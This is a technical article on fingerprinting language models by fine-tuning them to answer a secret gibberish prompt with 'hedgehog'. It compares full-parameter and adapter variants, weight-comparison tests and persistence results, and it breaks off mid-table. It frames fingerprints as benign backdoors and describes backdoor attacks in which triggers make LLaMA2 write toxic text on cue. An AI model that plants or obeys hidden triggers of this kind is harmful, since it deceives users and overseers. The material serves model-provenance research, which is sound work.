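# Fingerprinting a language model by fine-tuning it to give a set answer: full-parameter and adapter variants

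## What a planted fingerprint is and what it is meant to show

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that come from a long and expensive training run. Anyone who gets a copy can run the model, train it further and publish the result under a new name. Model fingerprinting techniques let a developer check whether somebody else's model descends from their own. Some of these techniques use a planted fingerprint. Before release, the developer trains the model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret prompt, and later tries the same prompt on any model they suspect.

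Many developers release their models' weights under licences with conditions. Some forbid commercial use and others ask for credit. A user can ignore these conditions, fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), and present the result as their own. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a planted fingerprint for text-generating models with such users in mind. Training these models is a large investment. Xu and colleagues note that Meta's first LLaMA model took 23 days to train on 2,048 A100 processors.

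Some disputes of this sort have become public. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model, Miqu, to the sharing site Hugging Face. The head of the French company Mistral then confirmed that it was an internal model, which an employee of a partner firm had leaked (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). Later that year a three-person team that included two Stanford undergraduates released a model, Llama 3-V, then apologised and took it down. The students admitted that its architecture was "very similar" to that of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest (Peng, *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*).

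A planted fingerprint is an attempt to prepare in advance the kind of evidence that turned up by luck in the Llama 3-V affair. Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua, whose account appears in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, said that his team had scanned and labelled the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, and had never published the data. Llama 3-V could still read the slips, and it made the same mistakes as Tsinghua's model. Nobody had added that skill as a mark of ownership.

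In a more recent case, the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer found the base model's name by intercepting the product's network traffic. If the name had not been exposed there, outsiders would have had only the model's answers to go on. The use turned out to be legitimate, since Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, describes an authorised commercial partnership. A fingerprint can therefore provide evidence only of descent, not of wrongdoing. Cursor also said that the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2, which gives an idea of how much further training a suspect model may have gone through.

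### From planting to verification

In the procedure of Xu and colleagues, a publisher plants a fingerprint in a finished model $M(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its weights, and then releases the model. The publisher first chooses a fingerprint pair $(x, y)$. The key $x$ is a secret prompt; in most of their experiments it is a jumble of Chinese, Japanese and arbitrary characters followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The answer $y$ is the Japanese word for hedgehog. The publisher then briefly trains the model to produce $y$ when it receives $x$, which changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta^P$.

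The publisher then releases $M(\theta^P)$ and keeps $x$ private. The answer can be public, since knowing it does not help anyone find the prompt that produces it. A stranger downloads the model and trains it on any data they choose, which gives new weights $\theta^U$. The publisher neither controls this training nor sees the data. This is harder than the setting in earlier work on smaller classifiers, where the fingerprinting methods relied on knowing the stranger's task or having similar data.

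Later, the publisher finds the stranger's model, now called the suspect model, and enters $x$. If the model outputs the word for hedgehog, it probably descends from the publisher's model, because an unrelated model would be unlikely to answer that particular gibberish with that word.

How the publisher enters $x$ depends on access. In black-box verification, the tester can only send prompts through an interface and read the answers, as any customer can. In white-box verification, the tester also has the suspect model's weights. Xu and colleagues consider the black-box case arguably more practical to plan for, since someone who has taken a model against its licence may well prefer to sell access and keep the weights hidden.

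### The machinery underneath

What exactly changes when the publisher plants a pair? A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in its embedding table, where every vocabulary entry has a row of $d$ numbers. These rows pass through a stack of layers that combine information from different positions in the text, and the stack ends in a vector $h_i$ for the position to be filled. A final matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ convert this vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

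$$p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i + b).$$

The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats.

The division that matters for fingerprinting is between the embedding table, which Xu and colleagues write as $\theta_E$, and all the other weights, $\theta_n$. In LLaMA2 7B, which they used in many of their tests, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. That is about 131 million numbers, or about 2% of the model.

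Fine-tuning adjusts weights by next-token loss. Given a prompt $x$ and a wanted answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

The loss is large when the model gives the wanted tokens little probability and close to zero when it gives them nearly all. The training program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The same procedure can teach a model to summarise letters or to say "hedgehog". The publisher can let training change all the weights, only the embedding table, or the embedding table together with a small private add-on. This choice accounts for much of the difference between one planted fingerprint and another.

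Security researchers already had a name for this kind of result. They call it a backdoor, a hidden association between a trigger in the input and a fixed output that leaves the model's behaviour on other inputs more or less unchanged. Attackers can install one by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the output they want. Xu and colleagues use this attack for the publisher's benefit, and their threat model treats the publisher as the attacker, with full control of the weights up to release and none afterwards. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, also describe their fingerprint as a benign backdoor. Studies that Xu and colleagues cite had found that backdoors in the form of instructions hold up well when someone fine-tunes the model later, which is alarming in an attack but useful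 in a fingerprint.

### Watermarks, and fingerprints nobody planted

People often confuse fingerprints with watermarks, and the literature has added to the confusion. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in what a model writes, such as a slight preference for certain words, that lets a detector recognise the text as machine-made. A fingerprint marks the model itself and need not leave any trace in the text the model writes for ordinary users.

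One kind of watermark falls between the two and is aimed at distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. In September 2026 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Some providers watermark the answers they serve, hoping the pattern will resurface in a model trained on them. Distillation needs no access to the original weights, whereas a planted fingerprint is meant to reveal reuse of the weights themselves.

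Specialists have not settled on terms. Xu, Wang and colleagues complain that earlier researchers with the same aim called their own method a watermark. Xu, Yue and colleagues point out that "fingerprint" once referred only to methods that leave the model unchanged. They now also use it for planted fingerprints, which they call invasive, and call the original kind intrinsic.

An intrinsic fingerprint is a distinctive feature that a model already has, such as a pattern in its weights, in its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text), or in its answers to a fixed set of questions. A developer who took no precautions before release can still use one. Intrinsic fingerprints are less reliable, at least when only the model's answers are available, because similar answers need not mean shared weights. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification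 and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, cite evidence that models of different origin give nearly identical responses to many open-ended prompts. Planting a fingerprint avoids this problem because the publisher can choose a response that no other model would give.

### The case against comparing weights

One possible objection to planted fingerprints is that secret prompts are unnecessary when the weights are available. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights far less than training from scratch does, so a derivative's weights should be close to its parent's, and an unrelated model's should be much further away. One could then identify derivatives by measuring this distance and setting a threshold.

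Xu and colleagues tried this on LLaMA2 7B and fourteen other models of about the same size and design, eleven of them derivatives and three unrelated. For each they computed the L2 distance to LLaMA2, the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, and averaged it across layers. They did the same for the activations that a short test sentence produced. Eight of the fourteen, sorted by weight distance:

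| Model | Derived from LLaMA2 7B? | Weight distance | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes | yes | 1.53 | 220 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | yes | 4.15 | 226 |
| WizardLM | yes | 82.8 | 2,920 |
| Code Llama | yes | 93.3 | 2,280 |
| XGen | no | 115 | 2,890 |
| LLaMA (first generation) | no | 121 | 1,010 |
| Amber | no | 145 | 4,670 |
| Llemma | yes | 189 | 3,980 |

Nous-Hermes's weights are very close to those of its parent, LLaMA2. Llemma, a mathematics model that also descends from LLaMA2, is further from it than any of the three unrelated models. Xu and colleagues concluded that comparing weights directly is not feasible, because the shift depends on the user's training method and data.

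That is a little strong for the weight column alone. A threshold of 100 would have sorted thirteen of the fourteen models correctly, all but Llemma. But one would have to see the answers before picking that threshold, and the gap between Code Llama and XGen is narrow. The other measures do worse. By activation distance, the unrelated first-generation LLaMA is closer to LLaMA2 than four of its true derivatives are, and related and unrelated models also overlap on the two output-layer measures.

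Later work suggests that the problem was the distance measure. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the same L2 distance with a measure less sensitive to the amount of training. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, whose order is arbitrary and depends on the random numbers from which training began. Fine-tuning changes what a unit does but not its position. The test therefore matches every unit in one model to its most similar counterpart in the other and checks whether unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. For independently trained models, the matching is scrambled. The test converts the degree of order into a p-value, the probability of seeing at least that much order by chance.

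This approach identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairings of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. It correctly placed Llemma even though that model had been trained on a reported 750 billion further tokens, 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2. The tests also linked the leaked Miqu model to Llama 2 70B.

Someone who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the hidden units, which ruins the ordering without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that first realigns the units by their activations. This test withstands shuffling but does not give an exact p-value.

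Zhang and Goldstein compute the rotation that best maps one model's embedding table onto another's, then test whether it is closer to a reordering of columns than would be expected by chance. On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, their method had an accuracy of 1.000. PDF and HuRef, two earlier methods that also use only the weights, scored 0.996 and 0.992. REEF, which compares internal representations and so has to run both models, scored 0.892.

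The newest work mostly tries to distinguish relations between models more finely. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) examined over 110 pairs of models using the singular values of their weight matrices, which summarise how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Every method they compared gave high similarity scores to models with a common base, but the older methods had trouble with subtler relations, such as two sizes of model from the same series. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the singular values of a single type of matrix, without prompting or running the model.

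The 2024 verdict therefore still stands for raw distance but holds up less well for weight comparison in general. Anyone who has both sets of weights can now use good tests that require no planting, which weakens the case for any planted fingerprint that itself needs the suspect's weights. Xu and colleagues' other objection still applies, because the weights of a suspect available only as an online service cannot be compared. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on black-box fingerprinting, reports that black-box methods are much less reliable than white-box ones. A planted answer is most useful in this black-box setting, where the suspect can only be queried.

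### Six criteria and a score

A fingerprint that works once in a laboratory may still be useless to a publisher. Xu and colleagues list six properties a practical one should have.

*Harmlessness* means that planting the pair has not damaged the released model's ordinary performance, and *effectiveness* means that the released model gives $y$ when it receives $x$. *Efficiency* means that the method is simple to implement and needs little extra training. The paper's recipe takes under a minute on one A100 processor for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Persistence* means that the model should still give $y$ after someone has fine-tuned it on an unknown dataset.

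*Robustness* covers two largely unrelated requirements. Prompts that merely resemble the key should not trigger the answer, or users could find the fingerprint by guessing, and the fingerprint should survive whichever training method the user chooses. *Reliability* means keeping the risk low that a publisher falsely claims someone else's model.

Papers use these terms differently. Russinovich and colleagues, who revised the list to account for a determined thief, use "robustness" to mean that a fingerprint survives fine-tuning and other changes to the weights. They use "persistence" to mean that it survives changes in how someone runs the model, such as standing instructions that alter its style or filters on its output. They also add unforgeability, which is similar to reliability but stricter.

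Effectiveness and persistence share one measure, the fingerprint success rate. With $n$ keys $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that all have the same answer $y$, it is the share of keys to which the model gives that answer:

$$\mathrm{FSR}_{\text{pre}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M(\theta^P)(x_i) = y\right]$$

$$\mathrm{FSR}_{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[M(\theta^U)(x_i) = y\right]$$

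The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in their weights. The publisher releases $\theta^P$, and the stranger ends up with $\theta^U$. By default, Xu and colleagues have the model choose its most probable next token at every step, so that the same key always gives the same answer.

In most of their experiments $n$ is 10, so a single model's score moves in steps of ten percentage points. A publisher has to decide how high a score justifies a claim. Xu and colleagues require 100 per cent unless they specify otherwise, so a suspect model that has lost one pair out of ten falls below the threshold. Russinovich and colleagues require two correct answers out of ten.

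## The secret prompt, the set answer and the training data

A short Python script in the appendix of *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* produces the ten keys and everything else in the 2024 training set. The script starts from a list of 31 strings. Ten are classical Chinese phrases, including the opening formula of an imperial edict. Ten are the Japanese names of Pokémon such as Pikachu and Bulbasaur. The remaining eleven are sequences of tokens, such as "photometryDEFINE", that Xu and colleagues got by drawing random numbers and looking up the matching entries in LLaMA's vocabulary.

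To make a key, the script picks 8 to 15 scraps at random, with repeats allowed, then joins them and shuffles the characters. The shuffling breaks up the names and phrases, so the result means nothing in any language. The paper's example is nearly 80 characters long and mixes Chinese, Japanese, Cyrillic and Latin letters. Xu and colleagues call this string the secret. The script then adds the word FINGERPRINT in capitals, which they regard as the simplest possible instruction to treat the string as a fingerprint message.

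The script does this ten times and gives every key the same answer, ハリネズミ (*harinezumi*, "hedgehog"). It then adds 50 regularization samples, which are ordinary instructions and answers from the Flan Collection, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. This brings the training set to 60 examples.

The script also fixes the seed of its random number generator at 42, so anyone who runs it gets the same ten keys. This helps replication, but a publisher who wanted secret keys would need a different seed and preferably a different list.

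### Why the examples look like this

A gibberish prompt is useful because nobody types it by accident, so ordinary users never see the set answer, "hedgehog". Later training data is also unlikely to pair the same string with a different answer.

Although the sequence is rare, its individual tokens are not. Tokenizers break many Chinese characters into smaller pieces, and Xu and colleagues found those pieces in at least some of the datasets they later used to simulate further training by someone else. They mention this to rule out the explanation that the fingerprint survives because later training never touches its tokens. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead build both key and answer from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in the model's original training, on the theory that new associations with such tokens disturb little else and are rarely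 overwritten by later training.

The ten keys are a reserve in case later training erases some of them. Xu and colleagues did not try more than ten, to keep the method light, but suggest that others could. A reserve helps only a publisher who accepts a partial score, however. Suppose that each key has a 90% chance of surviving and that the keys survive or fail independently. The chance that all ten survive is then

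$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

while the chance that at least two survive is almost 1. Under the 100% threshold that Xu and colleagues normally apply, extra keys are extra chances to fail. (Independence is doubtful here, since the keys all lead to the same answer.)

They chose a single answer for simplicity, so "hedgehog" occurs in all ten pairs, as does the word FINGERPRINT, whereas each secret occurs in just one. Training can therefore lower the loss a good deal by linking FINGERPRINT, or gibberish in general, to "hedgehog", even if the model doesn't learn any secret exactly.

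To test whether the training makes a model bring up hedgehogs unprompted, Xu and colleagues had four fingerprinted models write 2,000 passages each from an empty prompt. The word appeared in one of the 8,000 passages, written by LLaMA2 7B, which defined it. The answer is public in their scheme anyway, so the result matters mostly as a sign that the fingerprint stays out of ordinary text.

The regularization samples are meant to protect the model's normal behaviour. Training only on nonsense prompts with a nonsense answer could make the model produce nonsense in general. Xu and colleagues therefore mix in five normal examples for each fingerprint pair to keep normal answers intact. They used this ratio throughout but admit that it may not be the best one, since the right ratio could depend on the model's design or size.

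Training on sixty examples is also quick. The earlier fingerprinting method closest to that of Xu and colleagues would need 14,000 examples for a typical film-review task. They estimate that training LLaMA2 13B on that many would take roughly four to five hours, compared with under a minute on one A100 for their own method. But when Cai and colleagues ran the full-parameter variant with its default settings on four models of about 7 billion parameters, it took between 25 and 50 minutes per model, which is still short compared with training a model.

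### The Simple and Dialogue Templates

Xu and colleagues call the bare form of the key, a secret followed by FINGERPRINT, the Simple Template, and they use it in most of their experiments. For black-box verification they prefer the Dialogue Template, a longer form that wraps the same kind of secret in a conversation.

The Dialogue Template opens with a stock sentence about a curious user and a helpful assistant, adapted from the chat model Vicuna. The user asks the assistant to decrypt a message, gives the secret, and adds the hint that this is a FINGERPRINT message. The assistant replies that, based on its fingerprint, the message is "hedgehog". For this template, the regularization samples come from another dataset, Evol-Instruct V2, because its format is closer to a conversation.

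The longer Dialogue Template looks more like text the model has already been trained on. Its training loss starts at around 1, while the Simple Template's often starts above 3. If these are averages per token, as usual, a loss of 1 means the model gives each target token a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 3 means about 5%. Training therefore has less to change with the Dialogue Template, and the full-parameter variant works much better with it.

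The choice of template is separate from the choice of which weights to train, and later papers combine the two differently. As a result, *Instructional Fingerprinting* can refer to different methods in different comparisons. For example, *EverTracer* (2025) uses a version that combines the Dialogue Template with LoRA as a baseline.

### How easily can someone guess a key?

A user who finds a key can train the model to answer it differently, so the key must be hard to guess. Even eleven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow more than $10^{49}$ sequences, so nobody will find the exact string by trial and error. But a guesser doesn't need the exact string if the model also reacts to similar ones.

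Xu and colleagues tested this with fresh secrets from the same sources. They planted the fingerprint in four models by full-parameter training with the Dialogue Template, then trained each model further on three datasets, which gave twelve models. Ordinary prompts never produced the hedgehog. The imitation keys never produced it in eight models and produced it 0.9% of the time in two others. In the last two, both LLaMA2 models trained further on the Dolly instruction dataset, they produced it 19.6% and 35.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this a security trade-off but still consider a successful guess unlikely, because the secrets are random. That reasoning is hard to accept for the Dolly models, because someone who knows how the keys are made needs only a few attempts if one imitation in three works.

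Cai and colleagues found much looser behaviour. They tested chat models directly after planting the fingerprint, using 500 strings of 11 to 15 tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and arranged in the form of a fingerprint message. The fingerprint answer came back for 65.6% of the strings on Llama 2 7B Chat, 83.4% on Vicuna, 24.8% on AmberChat and none on Gemma. (Their paper lists the complements of these figures under the heading "reliability".)

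Cai and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding dialogue, which they say can trigger the answer by itself. One of their experiments supports this explanation. Adding dialogue to their under-trained-token fingerprint raised the share of false triggers from 5.6% to 23.8% on Llama 2 Chat, and from zero to 44.4% on AmberChat. But the jumbled strings seem to contribute too. When Cai and colleagues used Xu-style secrets in their own training procedure, which uses one pair and no ordinary examples, every random string triggered the answer on Llama 2 Chat and Gemma, though none did on Vicuna.

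A likely cause is that none of the 60 examples pairs a wrong piece of gibberish with some other answer. The regularization samples only teach the model that normal prompts get normal answers. The earlier method, described in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (2022), uses a combination of common words, "green idea nose", as its trigger. To prevent this problem, it adds training examples that contain only part of the combination and keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to react to the whole combination and ignore fragments. Xu and colleagues borrowed the three words for a comparison but did not add such counterexamples to their own training set.

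A loose trigger, where other gibberish also produces the set answer, weakens the publisher's evidence only a little, because an unrelated model is still unlikely to answer gibberish with "hedgehog". The main risk is that a user will notice the odd behaviour and train it away.

### Does it matter that the key is an instruction?

The method is named for the idea that a model retains an instruction better than an isolated trigger word. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues saw short triggers weaken during later training. They suspected that a few tokens can't support a reliable association, especially when later training can change those tokens' vectors.

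The idea came from earlier work on attacks. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned the training data of FLAN-T5, a model that already follows instructions, on four text-classification tasks so that a trigger would force the label the attacker wanted. One trigger was the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". It worked 21% of the time on average when inserted into the texts to be classified, 36% when inserted into the instruction that came with each text, and 66% when it replaced the instruction entirely. Plausible instructions that ChatGPT wrote for the purpose worked 95% of the time. Xu, Ma and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models attend more to instructions than to the material the instructions apply to.

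This is fairly clean evidence, because the same sentence has a stronger effect when it is moved into the instruction. But it measures how well a backdoor works immediately, and a fingerprint also has to last. Most of the models in the 2024 paper are base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the conjecture does not obviously apply to them.

The 2024 paper compares its keys with four simpler ones:

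- *BadNet* uses the rare token "cf".
- *AddSent* uses the sentence about the 3D movie.
- *WLM* uses "green idea nose". The words are individually common because, as *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* points out, a filter can easily catch a single rare word.
- *Direct* uses the word FINGERPRINT alone, without a secret.

The following success rates are for the full-parameter variant with the Simple Template, after further training on ordinary instruction or conversation data. Ten of the eleven models are decoders, the now standard design in which one network processes the prompt and generates the answer. The eleventh, mT5, uses separate networks for these two steps.

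| Method | Key | Ten decoder models | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | cf | 0% | 6% |
| AddSent | I watched this 3D movie | 14–30% | 24% |
| WLM | green idea nose | 14–30% | 32% |
| Direct | FINGERPRINT | 32–40% | 38% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | secret string and FINGERPRINT | 32–44% | 78% |

The rare-token fingerprint disappears completely from the decoder models, and the two borrowed phrases do somewhat better. Most of the remaining gain comes from the word FINGERPRINT. Adding the secret string raises the average over the ten decoder models only from 37.2% to 40.6%. On Mistral 7B, the full key does worse than that word alone, at 32% versus 38%.

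Even that small average gain may mean nothing. Vicuna went through only one kind of further training, so with ten keys its scores should be multiples of 10%, yet the paper reports 38% for Direct and, in the embedding-only variant, 46% for the full key. Direct should score either 0% or 100%, because its prompt is always the same and, with deterministic decoding, a given model either produces the answer or doesn't. Xu and colleagues presumably averaged over repeated runs, but without knowing how much those runs varied, we can't conclude much from a difference of three or four points.

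Length also doesn't explain the table well. Xu and colleagues group Direct with their own method as "elongated artifacts" that resist erasure better, but Direct's trigger, FINGERPRINT, is one word, while the borrowed trigger "I watched this 3D movie" is five. Something else must account for the difference, possibly the trigger's position. In the original attacks the trigger sits inside a longer ordinary text, whereas in Direct it is the whole prompt. If the comparison kept that arrangement, the borrowed triggers were at a disadvantage from the start.

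For mT5, the secret string raises the score from 38% to 78%. FLAN-T5, the model in the 2023 attack experiments, also has a separate encoder and decoder, which may or may not be a coincidence. The secret string helps the decoder models too in the F-Adapter variant, where Direct reaches 68–78% and the full key reaches 100%. So the string's value for persistence depends heavily on which weights the publisher trains. A publisher would need the string anyway for secrecy, since anyone could think of typing FINGERPRINT.

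None of the comparisons uses a secret string without the word FINGERPRINT, so they cannot isolate the effect of the instruction. Cai and colleagues come closest to doing so. Their keys are strings of under-trained tokens with no instruction, and their fingerprint on Llama 2 7B Chat survived further training on each of four datasets. An instruction is therefore not necessary for a lasting fingerprint, at least with tokens as unusual as these. In their limitations section, Xu and colleagues leave the question of why instruction-style examples are so hard to forget to future work.

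### Other keys, and a single key

The recipe would be of little use to other publishers if it worked only with certain strings, so Xu and colleagues tried three more sets of keys on LLaMA2 7B. The first draws different Chinese phrases, Japanese text and tokens from the same three sources. The second consists only of random vocabulary tokens. The third replaces each original secret with its MD5 hash, a string of 32 hexadecimal digits computed from the text with a standard formula.

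After further training on five instruction datasets, the original keys and the first two alternatives all had a success rate of 100%. The MD5 keys averaged 92%, or 46 correct answers out of 50 if each of the five resulting models received ten keys. Hashes had already worked as triggers in the 2023 attack experiments, in which Xu, Ma and colleagues trained LLaMA2 7B to write toxic text on cue. One trigger text succeeded 92.8% of the time and its MD5 hash 95.4%, while a second text succeeded 95.8% of the time and its hash 93.8%.

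All the 2024 results on alternative keys come from the F-Adapter variant, which was already scoring 100%, so they can show that a key is bad but can't rank the good ones. They show that the exact source of the gibberish matters little in that variant. All of them use the word FINGERPRINT and the answer "hedgehog", so the results don't show whether another instruction or answer would work as well.

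The smallest version of the method uses one key. One fingerprint pair and five regularization samples make six training examples, and Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA2 7B on them, again with the F-Adapter. They then trained the result further on each of five datasets, with tens of thousands of examples in most cases. With a single key, each of the resulting models can only pass or fail:

| Key | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | ShareGPT | NI v2 | Dolly 2 |
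|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green idea nose | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| FINGERPRINT | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| secret string and FINGERPRINT | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Here the fingerprint survives with the secret string but not with the bare word on three of the five datasets. This is a larger advantage for the secret string than in the full-parameter comparison, although five trials on one model are not many. The bare word failed on both Alpaca datasets, the largest of the five at 52,000 examples each. But it also failed on ShareGPT, which has 15,000 examples and is no larger than the two datasets it survived, so the amount of further training cannot be the whole explanation.

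## Training all the parameters

The most direct way to plant a fingerprint is to fine-tune all of the model's weights on the fingerprint pairs and the regularization samples. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* calls this full-parameter variant SFT, for supervised fine-tuning.

The main advantage of training all the parameters is that verification takes only a handful of queries through a paid interface, because the released model gives the planted answer without any add-on. Verifying the F-Adapter variant requires the suspect model's embedding table, which a company that sells access has no reason to share. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend the full-parameter variant when a suspect model is available only through an interface. They also suggest that a publisher could plant both kinds of fingerprint for extra security.

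Training every weight with Adam, the usual optimiser, typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, partly because Adam keeps two running averages for each one. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needs roughly 200 gigabytes, while an A100 processor has at most 80. Xu and colleagues report a time of under a minute for LLaMA2 13B on one A100, which is probably for a variant that trains fewer weights. The 25 to 50 minutes that Cai and colleagues measured on smaller models is a safer guide to how long full-parameter training takes.

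### The first recipe and its problems

Xu and colleagues first tried full-parameter training on eleven models with the Simple Template, and the models learned the pairs easily. When Cai and colleagues later used the published code, all four of their chat models also gave the planted answer straight after training.

Scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell so far that Xu and colleagues write of "overfitting-induced model collapse". Overfitting means that a model fits a few training examples so closely that it gets worse at other tasks. After further training, only 32–44% of the fingerprint keys still worked on the decoder models.

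How bad a score of about 40% is depends on how many correct answers the publisher requires. For every model except Vicuna, the score is an average over five user models, each trained on a different dataset. If the average is 44%, at most two of the five can have kept all their keys, and if it is 32%, at most one can. A publisher who requires a perfect score would therefore fail to identify most of these user models. Russinovich and colleagues use a looser rule that requires only two correct answers out of ten, so four surviving keys would be more than enough.

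But an average of 40% could also mean that two models kept everything and three kept nothing, and then no rule would help with those three. Vicuna's 40% comes from a single dataset, which suggests that partial loss happens, but the averages don't show how common it is.

Xu and colleagues suspected that training all the weights had changed them too much, which would explain both the damage to the model and the fading of the fingerprint, so they turned to variants that train fewer weights. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they later fixed the full-parameter variant while still training every weight. They did so by changing the template around the key and which part of the text the loss is computed on.

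### Scoring only the answer

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying its next-token probabilities together. For a key of $n$ tokens followed by an answer of $m$ tokens,

$$p(x, y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \; \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the products into sums and gives the loss for the whole text:

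$$L_{\text{whole}} = \underbrace{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}_{\text{key}} \;\; \underbrace{-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})}_{\text{answer}}$$

The first recipe minimises both sums, while the repaired recipe minimises only the second, which equals $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The training program still feeds the key into the model but ignores the model's predictions until the answer begins.

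Xu and colleagues first trained the model to predict every token of the fingerprint pairs, as models do in their original training. Researchers who extract training data from language models mostly recover passages from that stage, so imitating it seemed a good way to make the model memorize the pairs.

For a random key, though, most of that effort is wasted, because the publisher types in the key during verification and the model only has to produce the answer. The example key in the paper has nearly 80 characters and the answer has five, so if each character counts as one token, about 94% of the predictions scored in training are of characters in the key. No rule connects one character of a random string to the next, so the model can improve on these only by memorizing them. Some loss remains even if it memorizes every key perfectly. If the ten keys begin with ten different characters,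 the model can do no better than give each a probability of one tenth, for an average loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on the first character.

Training on the whole text can also do harm, because the weights that predict the key's characters also predict ordinary text. If a key begins with "sky" and then "7", this training raises the probability of "7" after an opening "sky", which is wrong for almost any real text that begins that way. Similar errors across 80 characters and ten keys make the damage to benchmark scores less surprising. Xu and colleagues blame the noise in the secrets for much of that damage, and found that answer-only loss consistently reduced it.

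They also found that the fingerprint lasted longer. They suggest that later training data contains the first few tokens of a key more often than the full key, so it more easily overwrites what the model learned about those openings. The answer depends on the full key, which later data almost never contains.

This explanation is incomplete. Whole-text loss includes the same answer term, and verification doesn't depend on whether the model has forgotten how to write the key. Overwriting the openings may also disturb weights that the answer relies on, or the answer may get too small a share of the training when the key makes up most of the text. Xu and colleagues did not test either possibility.

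Answer-only loss should also keep the key more secret. Whole-text loss trains the model to write the key, and the extraction research that inspired the first recipe is about getting models to output text learned this way.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* gives contradictory accounts of the loss, which is a problem for anyone reproducing its two recipes. According to the captions under both example prompts, the loss covers only the output, but according to the discussion of the repair, the main Simple Template experiments trained on the whole text. The discussion is probably right, since otherwise the loss would not have needed changing.

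### Changing the template

The other change is the Dialogue Template, whose training loss starts at about 1, compared with more than 3 for the Simple Template. In the Dialogue Template, the assistant's reply already reads "Based on my fingerprint, the message is" before the model has to produce "hedgehog". A short answer has to follow, so training only has to teach the model which one. In the Simple Template, the Japanese animal name comes after a string of gibberish and one English word, and nothing in that text suggests that an animal name will come next.

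The two starting losses may not be fully comparable. If the average for the Dialogue Template includes the stock phrases around the secret, some of the drop occurs only because those phrases are easy to predict.

Xu and colleagues compared combinations of template, loss and trainable weights on LLaMA2 7B. To keep the comparison manageable, they measured damage to the model with a single benchmark, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description. The best combination was the Dialogue Template with answer-only loss and full-parameter training. Planting the pairs with LoRA hurt HellaSwag performance less, but later training erased them more easily.

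The conference version of *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* lists the Simple Template as part of the repair. This must be a misprint, because the captions in the same version name the Dialogue Template. A reader who followed the list would get one of the weaker combinations.

### How well the repaired fingerprint lasts

Xu and colleagues then planted the repaired fingerprint in four models and trained each one further on three datasets separately. Each run made three passes over its dataset, for a total of about 156,000 examples with Alpaca-GPT4 or about 45,000 with either of the others. In the following table, near misses are prompts with a new secret of the same kind as the real ones, and the last column is the share of near misses that produced the planted answer.

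| Model | Later training data | Success, temperature 0 | Success, temperature 0.7 | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | Alpaca-GPT4 | 100% | 97.5% | 0% |
| LLaMA2 7B | ShareGPT | 100% | 96.3% | 0.9% |
| LLaMA2 7B | Dolly | 100% | 91.3% | 19.6% |
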